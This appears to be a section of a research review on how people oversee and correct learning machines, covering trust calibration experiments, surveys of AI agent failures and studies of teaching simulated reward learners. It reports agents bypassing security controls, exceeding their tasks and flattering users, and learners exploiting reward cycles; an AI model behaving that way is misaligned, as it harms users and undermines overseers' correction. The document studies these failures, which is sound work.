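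Participants first saw one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three showed two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also showed one of each, and explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

This disclosure of the system's limitations affected how people rated individual cases, but had no reliable effect on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. People who received it reported more trust, with an average rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with about 67 among those who saw no examples. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance, including its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The two groups' calibration differed on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy.

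The disclosure itself may not have made the difference, because the people who received it had also seen two examples. Their ratings did not differ reliably from those of people who saw one confident and one unconfident prediction without the disclosure.

The cases people saw appeared to matter far more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of 15 images, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust in individual predictions. The introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to notice differences in prediction quality.

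Their measure of calibration makes this conclusion less secure. It is the distance between a person's rating and the system's performance, which for most comparisons meant its performance on that person's own set of images. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose set contained 75% correct predictions would be 5 points out, and people whose set contained 50% would be 20 points out. The set would then explain much of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in quality. In the trust ratings themselves, the set accounted for about 6% of the variation and the introduction for a further 5%.

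Ventura and colleagues expected calibration to improve as people worked through the cases. They found no evidence that it did, but they could not test this directly because their models of calibration over time did not produce reliable estimates. They could only track trust, which fell very slightly from case to case. That trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the introductions.

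These results are consistent with the phishing experiments, where the benefit came from feedback, because the people judging skin lesions had none. A person who sees a melanoma score of 98 and never learns the diagnosis experiences the system's output but not its reliability. Most people can also recognise at least some fake emails without help, so they can catch some of a phishing detector's mistakes, but few can diagnose a mole. The researchers also included skin lesion cases where the information on the screen conflicted, such as a very high melanoma score beside a very low reliability score, and participants had no way to learn which score to believe.

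### Learning what stated confidence is worth

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave people feedback that they could not use to get better at the task itself. Each of 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was correct.

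The AI was correct half the time for everyone, but different groups saw different patterns of confidence. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly over 50 trials.

| Pattern of stated confidence | When the AI was more likely to be correct | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% confidence | 55% | 87% |
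| Underconfident | Above 25% confidence | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% confidence | 42% | 69% |

People who encountered an overconfident or underconfident AI eventually judged it as accurately as those who encountered the standard one. The reversed pattern was much harder to judge. In that group, 44% still judged at most 60% of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

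Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%:

log-odds of estimated accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's error, which is 1 minus the estimated accuracy if the AI was correct and 0 minus the estimated accuracy if it was wrong:

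new b = old b + alpha_b × error

new w = old w + alpha_w × error × log-odds of stated confidence

This resembles the rule by which the simulated dog learned from rewards, except that here the person is the learner. On average, people started with baseline trust b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. At those values, a person expects 89% accuracy when the AI states 90% confidence, and 29% when it states 10%. Now suppose that the AI states 90% and is wrong, and that both step sizes are 0.1, a value chosen for convenience. Then b falls to 0.51 and w falls to 0.49. The next time the AI states 90%, the person will expect 83% accuracy, down from 89%. When it states 10%, they will expect 36%, up from 29%.

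In this model, one confident mistake makes the person trust the AI's hesitant answers more. That change is correct if the AI's confidence really is reversed, but not if the mistake was bad luck. The people who eventually mastered the reversed pattern ended with w at about −2.15, so they had learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The others ended with w close to zero. They had learned not to take the confidence scores at face value, but they ignored the scores instead of reversing them.

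Each confidence score in this experiment is a description, and feedback taught people how to interpret it. People kept using the scores because they varied from one answer to the next and remained useful throughout. In Lejarraga and Gonzalez's experiments with gambles, by contrast, experience largely replaced the description. The conditions here also favoured learning. People found out within seconds whether each answer was correct, and the scores for correct and wrong answers overlapped so little that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the trials correctly. People who use ordinary systems would probably learn more slowly.

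### From one task to another

Someone who has seen a language model get one question right or wrong still has to guess how it will do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people get from what they have seen a model do to what they expect it to do elsewhere.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people generalise between whole tasks. They had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI assistant to find grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying orders. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves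 or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If that relationship holds across the whole range, someone who ended a task believing the AI was 90% accurate would start the next with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who ended it believing the AI was 30% accurate.

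Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, since they expect a rational user to start afresh with each task. But carrying over some of the belief seems reasonable when the same system does both tasks. A person who has seen an assistant fail at grammar has learned something about how well it was built. The habit misled people here because of the accuracy levels the researchers chose. After the 90% task, accuracy on the remaining two tasks averaged 45%, and after the 30% task, it averaged 75%. The AI was therefore likely to do worse on the next task if it had just done well, and participants had no way of knowing this.

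Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The benchmark was Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a belief should change in response to new evidence. In this experiment it gives:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n0 + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of outcomes the person has seen so far in the task. The last term, n0, is the strength of their initial belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier trials. Suppose a person starts at 60% with n0 equal to 4, and the AI gets its first answer wrong. The rule gives a change of (0 − 0.6) / 5, so the estimate should drop 12 points to 48%. If the person updates at half that rate, it drops only to 54%.

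Biswas and colleagues estimated n0 by asking people, before each task, what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong, so the benchmark depends partly on people's forecasts of their own reactions. When the outcomes came, people's beliefs moved about half as far as those forecasts implied. This looks like another difference between description and experience, since an imagined mistake had more influence than a real one. The experiment did not test that idea, however. Whether the pattern holds elsewhere matters to anyone who relies on overseers to correct their own views of a machine.

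People's estimates of the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they let it answer, and mattered more than their confidence in their own ability. Someone whose estimate lagged behind the evidence would tend to keep relying on a poor assistant or avoiding a good one.

### Failures people have met and failures they have read about

The experiments so far were about how often a machine is right. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked how seriously people take particular kinds of failure. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps for a person, such as changing a piece of software. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents did their work, and sorted the failures into 23 types, ranging from excessive flattery to bypassing a security control.

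They then recruited 73 people who used agents often. Each person considered five types of failure and read a scenario of about 150 words for each. They reported whether they had experienced that type of failure, and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to keep delegating work afterwards. This produced 365 ratings:

- 187 concerned failures that the person had experienced.
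- 114 concerned failures that the person had not experienced but found plausible.
- 64 concerned failures that the person found implausible.

On a five-point scale, people rated failures they had experienced as 0.60 points less serious than failures they found plausible but had not experienced, and 0.84 points less serious than ones they found implausible. They were also more willing to keep delegating after the kinds of failure they had experienced, by 0.87 points compared with the plausible kinds and 0.98 points compared with the implausible kinds. Mittal and colleagues say that this follows the description-experience gap in risky choice.

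The resemblance is real, but the study cannot show that the cause is the same. It did not assign people to experience a failure, so those who had experienced one may have differed from the rest in other ways. The sample also left out anyone who had given up on agents. If 100 people experience the same failure and 30 find it so serious that they stop using agents, a survey of frequent users will reach only the other 70, who think the failure is minor. The survey will then find that people who have experienced the failure think it is minor, even if the experience changed nobody's mind.

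People may also have been rating different events. A user reading about an agent exceeding its task may remember a time when an agent edited a file it shouldn't have touched and the change took a minute to undo. A user without such a memory has only the scenario to go on. In experiments with gambles, both groups face the same odds and payoffs, but this study has no equivalent control. It also asked people to judge how bad a failure was rather than to weigh probabilities.

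Another difficulty is that people can report only the failures they noticed. Across the 23 types of failure, the ones people rated as more serious were also the ones they thought were harder to notice. Some participants may have had a serious failure without knowing it, and so been counted as having no experience of it. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between types of failure, but it couldn't detect whether people caught the mild cases of a given type and missed the serious ones.

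Mittal and colleagues also suggest that people who have experienced a failure rate it as less serious because they know what to do about it. These people were more likely to propose rewriting their instructions or checking the agent's work, while those imagining a failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions. One participant described discarding all of an agent's changes, redoing the work by hand and checking every later change before accepting it, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious. If this explanation is right, experienced users' lower ratings may be accurate, because they have learned to limit the damage. A fairer test of the description-experience gap would randomly assign people either to read about a failure or to go through the same failure with a working agent.

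The study also found that people remember their experience of machines poorly. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to describe a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the relevant kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. After reading the scenarios, participants between them reported having experienced all 23. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who were asked about it said they had encountered it. An overseer who relies on memory may therefore know less about a machine than their months of use would suggest, and a written list of failures could help them recall what they have seen.

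### Two detectors with the same error rate

In the experiments with phishing, skin lesions and dots, the machine stayed the same. The assistant with three tasks came closest to changing. Its accuracy changed sharply when the task changed, and people were slow to adjust, but nothing they did caused the change. The researchers measured trust, agreement with the machine's advice, or expectations about its next answer. None of them asked participants how their feedback would change the machine.

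An overseer who knows how reliable a machine is cannot predict from that alone how a correction will change it. Suppose two phishing detectors each classify 90% of emails correctly and have so far made exactly the same mistakes. Both flag a genuine message from a bank, and the user corrects them. One detector stops flagging messages from that address. The other becomes less likely to flag any message that mentions a bank account, and begins to let fakes through. An overseer could know the 90% figure, from a description or from months of feedback, and still have no reason to expect one result over the other. They would need to know how each detector learns from a correction, or to have watched what it did after earlier ones.

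## What human teachers assume about how feedback changes a machine

People who correct a machine rely on a mental model of how it learns. Chuang and colleagues tried to infer that model from how well people teach. They kept the simulated dog in its garden of four tiles, but varied how the dog learned and compared people's success with each version. People should do best with a dog that learns from feedback in the way they expect.

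The comparison is fair only if the dogs are equally teachable. If one version were harder for everyone to teach, we couldn't infer anything about people's expectations from their failures with it.

### Equally easy for a perfect teacher

Chuang and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher needs the same average number of steps to teach a given policy to either of two Q-learners in the same environment, even if their discount factors and step sizes differ. The proof assumes that both step sizes are above zero, that in each situation the two learners initially rank the available actions in the same order, and that they make random moves equally often. The ideal teacher knows everything about the environment and the learner, and can give any amount of reward or punishment.

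The proof relies on two features of Q-learning. Each piece of feedback changes only one entry in the learner's table, and apart from its random moves, the learner acts only on which entry is highest. By choosing the right feedback, the teacher can move the entry to any value. Rearranging the update rule gives the feedback required:

feedback = (desired value − (1 − alpha) × old Q) / alpha − gamma × best Q in the next state

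Suppose that alpha is 0.9, a step has a value of 0, and the best action on the next tile is worth 0.5. Lowering the step's value to −0.27 takes feedback of −0.3 if gamma is 0 and −0.75 if gamma is 0.9. So whatever feedback one teacher gives the first dog, a second teacher can find feedback that puts the other dog's actions in the same order. If the dogs' random moves also match, they will take the same next step, and the teachers can repeat the process until both dogs reach the target policy at the same time. Neither dog can be quicker to teach, because the matching works in either direction.

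The researchers trained a program to teach simulated dogs to find out how many steps a perfect teacher would need. Its dogs took 11 steps on average over 1,000 runs. The best strategy is to get the dog to the far end of the garden with as little reward and punishment as possible, and then teach it to step right on every tile.

### Two thousand dogs

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had to pass a quiz on the instructions before training three dogs in turn. Training ended when the dog had learned to head for the door from every tile, or after 40 steps.

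Each person trained one of six types of dog. Four were Q-learners with a learning rate (alpha) of 0.9 and a discount factor (gamma) of 0, 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9. The other two were "action-signalling" learners, which treat feedback as a sign of whether the last step was correct and ignore what the next tile is worth. One keeps a running total of the feedback for each action, and the other keeps an average.

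A display called a "brain scanner" showed all participants the dog's current preferences and its plan for each tile. A squirrel marked each random move. For about half of the participants, the display also changed as they dragged the slider, so they could preview the effect of a reward or punishment before giving it. The others saw the effect only afterwards. The researchers told neither group the dog's learning algorithm or its parameters.

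| Type of dog | Success with preview | Success without preview | Average steps when successful, with preview | Average steps when successful, without preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, gamma = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learner, gamma = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learner, gamma = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learner, gamma = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action-signalling, total | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
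| Action-signalling, average | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

People succeeded about twice as often with a dog that gave weight only to immediate feedback as with one that gave later rewards a weight of 0.9. Even with the easiest dog, about half of the attempts failed. The preview did not reliably change whether people succeeded. Successful teachers who had the preview used about two fewer steps on average, but the statistical evidence for this difference was modest.

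Chuang and colleagues excluded 42 participants from the figures, mostly because they did not finish or the experiment malfunctioned. They also excluded 203 of the remaining 2,247 dogs because these had learned the policy in fewer than 11 steps, which the researchers attributed to luck and a misunderstanding of the task. For example, if a person punishes every step and the dog happens to walk left each time, the dog learns in only four steps to avoid stepping left on any of the four tiles.

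But 11 steps is an average, so a perfect teacher would sometimes finish sooner. Removing people's quickest successes while keeping the program's makes people look slower by comparison. It also lowers the share of people's dogs that learned the policy from about 41% to about 35%.

The people who succeeded changed their feedback for the same step during the lesson, rather than just giving each step a fixed reward or punishment. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's feedback for each step on each tile and gave it to 1,000 simulated dogs per person, none of the dogs learned the policy. The order matters because the second half of the lesson reverses the first.

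### Turning the dog round

An example with convenient numbers shows why a high gamma makes this reversal difficult. Suppose a teacher gives the full reward of 1 each time the dog steps left, until it reaches the far tile. With alpha at 0.9, stepping left is now worth 0.9 on each of the other three tiles. The dog then happens to step right, and the teacher rewards that with 1 too. On the next tile the dog steps left, as it has learned to do, and the teacher gives the full punishment of −1.

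If gamma is 0, this punishment lowers the value of stepping left from 0.9 to −0.81, and the dog will step right next time. If gamma is 0.9, the value falls only to 0.51, because the step leads back to the far tile, where stepping right is now worth 1.63, so the dog keeps stepping left. If the teacher keeps rewarding every step right and punishing every step left, the dog moves back and forth between the two tiles until the fifth punishment brings the value of stepping left below zero. The four extra punishments take eight extra steps, a fifth of the 40 allowed, and correct the dog's behavior on only one tile.

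The reward for turning round caused most of this trouble. If the teacher had given no feedback for that step, the step would still have gained a value of 0.73, enough for the dog to prefer stepping right on the far tile. A single punishment would then have taken the value of stepping left on the next tile to −0.22.

The slider adds to the difficulty because people could go no lower than −1. In the proof, teachers can give any amount of feedback, and in this example a punishment of −1.6 would have reversed the lesson at once. Chuang and colleagues report that a perfect teacher needs 11 steps whatever the values of alpha and gamma, so the limit may not matter to someone who avoids large rewards from the start. But it gives ordinary teachers less chance to recover from a mistake.

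### From success rates to assumptions

Chuang and colleagues call the dog with gamma at 0 and alpha at 0.9 people's "favorite student". Its behaviour is easy to predict and control one step at a time, and the researchers suggest that people assume they are teaching this kind of learner.

The evidence on gamma is fairly consistent, since success fell steadily as gamma rose. It is less clear whether people's assumptions caused this. According to the theorem, a perfect teacher would find the dogs equally easy to train, but small teaching mistakes can still badly set back a learner that is easy to teach perfectly. A person who knew that gamma was 0.9 might still fail because they could not plan several steps ahead. Telling some people the value of gamma could help separate these explanations. If they still failed, a wrong assumption could not be the whole problem.

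The evidence on step size is weaker. Every Q-learner in the experiment had a step size (alpha) of 0.9, so comparing them cannot show that people prefer a large one. The evidence has to come from the action-signalling dogs, and the clearest comparison is with the one that averages its feedback. It behaves like a Q-learner with gamma at 0 and a step size that shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the same step receives more feedback. People succeeded with it about 26% of the time, compared with about 49% for the dog whose step size stayed at 0.9.

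This difference makes sense in a task where the teacher must reverse an earlier lesson. Suppose a step has earned three rewards of 1. One full punishment then makes the step's value negative for the dog with gamma at 0 and alpha at 0.9. The averaging dog needs four, because it gives the old rewards as much weight as the new punishments.

But a fixed step size of 0.5 would also let one full punishment reverse any number of rewards. The results suggest that people do better with a learner that follows their latest feedback than with one that weights all past feedback equally, but they do not show how large a step people expect. The task also depended on changing what the learner had already learned. A learner that easily overrides earlier feedback might do badly when the teacher sometimes makes mistakes.

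### Feedback as a message

People may find a low gamma natural because they think of feedback as a comment on what the learner has just done. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) contrasted this view of feedback as communication with the standard reinforcement learning view of feedback as reinforcement. When feedback is communication, a dog takes a biscuit as a sign that it has done the right thing, whereas when feedback is reinforcement, the dog wants the biscuit itself and acts to get as many as it can.

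Parents who give a child a sticker for using the toilet may expect the child to use it again to get more stickers, or to understand that this is where they want the child to go. They would give the sticker either way, so watching them would not reveal which they expected.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), describe a learner that treats feedback as communication. It considers every policy the teacher might want and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each:

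probability of a policy, given the feedback ∝ probability of the feedback if the teacher wanted that policy × prior probability of the policy

Suppose the learner is on a tile where the correct step is either forward or back, and it initially gives each a probability of 50%. It assumes a teacher rewards a correct step nine times in ten and a wrong step one time in ten. If the teacher rewards a forward step, the learner's probability that forward is correct rises to 90%. A second reward raises it to about 99%. Further rewards make the learner more certain, but they don't give it a reason to seek more rewards.

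For a learner that maximises reward, every reward adds to the total. Some patterns of feedback therefore give the right message but the wrong incentive, and these patterns can be used to distinguish the idea that feedback is a message from the idea that it is an incentive.

### A dog that never goes home

A teacher wants a dog to follow a path to a house. The teacher gives +1 for each step forward, −0.5 for each step back, and +1 for entering the house, which ends the lesson. As messages about which actions are right or wrong, these scores are all accurate.

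Now consider a dog that maximises reward, with gamma at 0.9. It has reached the last tile before the house. Entering the house is worth 1. If the dog steps back instead, it loses 0.5, then earns 1 for stepping forward again, and finds itself on the last tile with the same choice as before. If it always steps back from there, the value of doing so is:

value of stepping back = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × value of stepping back

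The solution is 0.4 / 0.19, or about 2.1. This is more than twice what the dog would get for entering the house, so it walks back and forth outside the door indefinitely. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle, in which the learner returns to where it started with a net gain and can do so again.

The teacher could break the cycle by punishing backward steps by more than 0.71 or by giving less than 0.77 for forward steps. Raising the reward for entering the house would also work, but it would have to exceed 2.1, which is off the scale if the maximum is 1. The cycle also depends on gamma, which is how much the dog values later rewards. With these numbers, the dog goes into the house if gamma is below about 0.82, so a dog with a gamma of 0.45 would learn the task from the same feedback that keeps a dog with a gamma of 0.9 walking in a cycle.

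People who think of feedback as reinforcement should avoid creating such cycles, or remove them once the learner exploits them, while people who think of it as communication have no reason to worry about them.

### What people reward

Ho and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a three-by-three grid of tiles. A dog starts in one corner and has to follow a path along two sides to a house in the opposite corner, without entering the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible step on the grid. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between.

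The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step loop, which follows most of the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. On a scale from −1 to 1 for each step, a dog received an average total of 1.20 for completing the loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

Most of these people thought that dogs care about the total. When Ho and colleagues analysed the same responses for the 2019 paper, they found that 35 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. The researchers also used each person's own answers to judge whether a loop would appeal to a dog, and found that 36 people had still created at least one such loop. They seem to have known what they needed to foresee the problem, but not to have applied it while teaching.

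Not everyone followed the communication model either. Fifteen people fitted it closely, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. This makes a cycle even easier to find, because the dog can earn rewards walking in either direction. These teachers may have meant to teach the path first and the house later, or may have expected the dog to recognise that path tiles were alike. Most had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it.

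The scale mixed words such as "good dog" with physical rewards and punishments, and the words might have encouraged people to think of feedback as communication. Ho and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with 80 people. Half could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half only scolding and praise. At least one cycle appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

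People appear to think about punishing other humans in a similar way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

### Teaching a dog that takes no notice

A teacher who gives generous rewards at first might plan to reduce them later. To check this, the researchers had 37 people train one dog for eight game days. The dog's moves were scripted, so people's feedback had no effect on them. It improved over the first five days, was perfect on the sixth and seventh, and walked the six-step loop on the eighth. The total feedback for the loop was still positive for 24 of the 37 people, with an average of 0.67.

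When the dog performed perfectly for seven days instead of two, the average for the loop fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. The 41 people in this version gradually reduced their rewards, though they still gave the dog about 0.43 for each correct step along the path. The reduction is the best evidence against a simple version of the communication account, because the message that a step is correct stays true however often it is repeated. People may have thought the dog no longer needed the message, or they may have been trying to wean the dog off rewards.

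The scripted dog also shows that a teacher's experience can mislead. Everyone in the first version rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback and thought they had trained it reasonably well. They had given feedback and seen the dog improve, and nothing they saw showed that it would have improved anyway.

People's daily ratings of the dog's current ability were accurate, with an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. The 2015 paper reported 0.85 for improvement in what appears to be the same experiment, but the second version, with new participants, gave 0.49, close to the lower figure. Ho and colleagues suggest that judging a change may take more observations than judging a current state. An overseer who has to anticipate updates needs to understand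 how the learner changes, which people judged less accurately than its current ability.

### Watching the loop happen

In the last set of experiments, the learners did respond to feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people in each, and gave each person one of six learning algorithms to teach over ten game days. Four maximised reward and two treated feedback as communication. In one version the learners never made random moves, and in another the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto a white carpet.

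People taught all six algorithms to stay mainly on the path, but could reliably teach the whole task only to the two that treated feedback as communication. The other four tended to collect rewards along the path without finishing. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were often harder to teach because they were better at finding and exploiting these reward cycles.

A teacher could have taught the task to all six algorithms, including the two that treated feedback as communication. In simulations, the researchers did so with one fixed strategy, which gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards.

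But the people whose learners were going in circles did not move towards this strategy. Their rewards for steps along the path were no lower than those from people whose learners were finishing the task, and in the version with no random moves, they gave slightly larger rewards for the later steps. Someone who thinks of a reward as a message might respond to a learner that keeps stopping just before the end by repeating the message more strongly, but larger rewards along the path give a reward-maximising learner more incentive to keep circling.

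This matters for the difference between description and experience because these teachers had ten days of direct experience with the learner, controlled its feedback, and saw what happened after each step. They did not discover that their rewards were causing the problem, or at least did not act as if they had. The experiments recorded people's feedback, not their predictions, so some teachers may have expected the learner to turn back but not known what to do about it. Ten days may also have been too few for teachers to work out the effect of their rewards.

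### Messages that have to be false

The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results about learners that treat feedback as communication. In the nine-tile garden, people could reliably teach only these learners. In the four-tile garden, people did worse with them than with the Q-learner whose gamma was 0, succeeding with only about 26% to 33% of them.

The tasks probably explain the difference. On the path to the house, the teacher only needs to reward correct steps. In the smaller garden, the teacher must first teach the dog to move away from home and then teach it the opposite. A learner that treats each piece of feedback as evidence of the correct action is misled during the first half of the lesson. The more strongly it learns the wrong actions, the more feedback the teacher needs to correct them.

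A Q-learner with gamma at 0 and alpha at 0.9 avoids this difficulty. It doesn't maximise later rewards, so it doesn't go in circles, and its latest feedback largely replaces what came before. It can therefore learn from truthful feedback and recover quickly from misleading feedback. Both sets of experiments support the idea that people don't allow for a learner that maximises future rewards. They give weaker support to the idea that people apply one detailed model of the learner to every task.

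### Two correct answers and different feedback

Teachers' feedback may also depend on what they think the learner already knows. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) asked 243 people to guide a learner towards one of 64 objects. The objects varied in six features, such as shape and colour, each with two possible values. The teachers could see the target and rated each of the learner's choices on a five-point scale from very bad to very good.

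The learner's choices were scripted. Its first choice had nothing in common with the target, its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. On the fourth trial, every learner chose an object with two correct features, but the features differed:

- One kept the right shape and found the right pattern. Its average rating was −0.27 on a scale from −2 to 2.
- One kept the right colour and found the right pattern. Its average rating was −0.93.
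- One lost both shape and colour, but found the right pattern and tone. Its average rating was −1.32.

If people had rated only how close each object was to the target, the three learners would have received the same feedback. The third learner also revealed the most new information, since it had found two features that no earlier choice had tested. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers prefer to build on what they and the learner have already established, so they respond badly when the learner appears to abandon it.

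The ratings may have a simpler explanation. The established features were always shape and colour, in that order, so people who regard shape as the most important feature, and colour as more important than pattern or tone, would give the same ratings without considering what the learner believed. An experiment that changed which features came first could distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the rating is not a pure measure of how good the learner's choice was, and a learning rule that treats it as one will sometimes produce the wrong update.

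### What the preview could not show

Most of the teachers in these experiments learned about the machine from experience. The preview in the four-tile garden came closest to testing the effect of showing people the update in advance, but it did not compare description with experience. Both groups could see the dog's preferences before and after each piece of feedback. The preview only let people see the effect sooner and try different amounts before choosing one, so it was closer to free sampling than to a description of the rule.

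In theory, even an expert teacher does not always benefit from seeing the learner's current state. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, compared an ideal teacher who sees the learner's current hypothesis at every step with one who knows only where the learner started. Both know how the learner chooses its next hypothesis. For some types of learner, the teacher who sees each hypothesis is no faster. If the learner's choices involve no chance, the other teacher can work out its state without observing it. Seeing the state helps most when the learner's next hypothesis depends on its current one and the learner could move to any of several equally good alternatives.

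Human teachers in the garden, by contrast, could see the state but did not know the rule, and a preview of one update showed them only part of it. When the dog with gamma at 0.9 has just turned round on the far tile, a teacher who drags the slider to 1 sees its preference for stepping right grow stronger, as the teacher wants. The preview is accurate, but it doesn't show that the next punishment will fail on a different tile. A teacher who knew the rule could work this out, but would need several calculations and some idea of where the dog would go next.

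This may be why the preview saved a few steps without helping more people succeed. The preview could help people choose the size of a reward or punishment, but not see how one lesson would interfere with another. People may also have looked at it without using it, and the success rates don't show which explanation is right.

A direct test would have one group read the update rule, including alpha and gamma, while another group only watched the learner respond to feedback. Before each piece of feedback, both groups would predict what the learner would do next on that tile and its neighbours. Comparing their predictions with their teaching success would show whether people who failed had misunderstood the learner or had understood it but been unable to plan the lesson.

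## How observers judge whether a machine is learning

Chuang and colleagues let the teachers in their study see the dog's preferences, but people who supervise a machine often see only what it does. They have to judge from its behaviour whether anything inside it has changed, then decide whether to correct it, leave it alone or give up on it. Behaviour is a poor guide to internal change, even when the machine learns by a rule as simple as the dog's.

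### Five wrong turns

Suppose a cleaning robot has learned to turn left at a junction because there used to be dirt that way. Someone has since cleaned up the dirt, so turning left now earns no reward. The robot is a Q-learner with a learning rate (alpha) of 0.2 and a discount factor (gamma) of 0, and for simplicity it makes no random moves.

| Unrewarded left turns so far | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Next turn |
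|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | Left |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.200 | Left |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.200 | Left |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.200 | Left |
| 4 | 0.246 | 0.200 | Left |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.200 | Right |

The robot learned from all five mistakes, but an observer would see it make the same mistake five times and then, for no apparent reason, turn the other way. It learned most from the first mistake, which lowered the value of turning left by 0.12, while the fifth lowered it by only 0.05. An observer who shouted at the robot during the fifth turn would probably think the shouting had made it change direction.

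The delay can be much longer when the reward is many steps away. On an 8 × 8 grid, the shortest route between opposite corners takes 14 steps. If every value starts at 0 and the only reward is at the exit, the robot's first successful trip changes only the value of the last step. If it follows the same route every time, the change moves back one step per trip, so the value of the first step stays at 0 until the 14th trip.

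Random moves can also hide learning. Early in training, a robot with no preferences moves at random, but it learns from the outcomes of those moves. Later, suppose it still chooses at random among four directions on one step in ten. On average, a quarter of those choices match its preferred direction, so it leaves its preferred route on 7.5% of steps. On a 14-step route, it will stray at least once on about two trips in three (1 − 0.925^14), however well it has learned the way.

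### What 34 people saw in two robots

*Grounding Insight* looked for misreadings of this kind in 816 responses about how two robots were learning and 204 about how people would teach them. It describes three patterns:

- **People took exploration for a lack of learning.** One person wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all".
- **People overlooked gradual progress, or underestimated how long learning takes.** One thought that a robot had gained knowledge over its first attempts and lost it again when it made an error on the third.
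- **People thought the robot had the wrong priorities.** One decided that avoiding furniture was clearly a main goal, but that the robot got stuck when furniture was in its way.

The paper describes the patterns as common but gives no counts. Some of the remarks it quotes may be correct. One person said a robot seemed to be making its decisions randomly, which is a fair description of a Q-learner that does not yet favor any action. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the robot was learning nothing.

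In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first interviewed nine people, who thought aloud while watching a Q-learner cross a grid that represented a frozen lake. The interviewees talked about the learner's goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Some inferred goals it didn't have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its rewards referred to safety.

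The researchers then asked 34 people online about each of these four themes. The participants watched a cleaning robot on an 8 × 8 grid and a robotic arm that had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. Each person saw three videos of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. They gave four answers about each video, which produced the 816 responses.

People also rated how much of the task each robot had learned. On average, the ratings rose from one stage to the next. They were higher for the cleaning robot early on and for the arm later, which matched the robots' actual learning curves. The researchers based those curves on the rewards the robots collected, so the curves measured success at the task. The ratings are therefore compatible with the three patterns, because people can follow a robot's success quite accurately and still miss learning that has not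 yet affected it.

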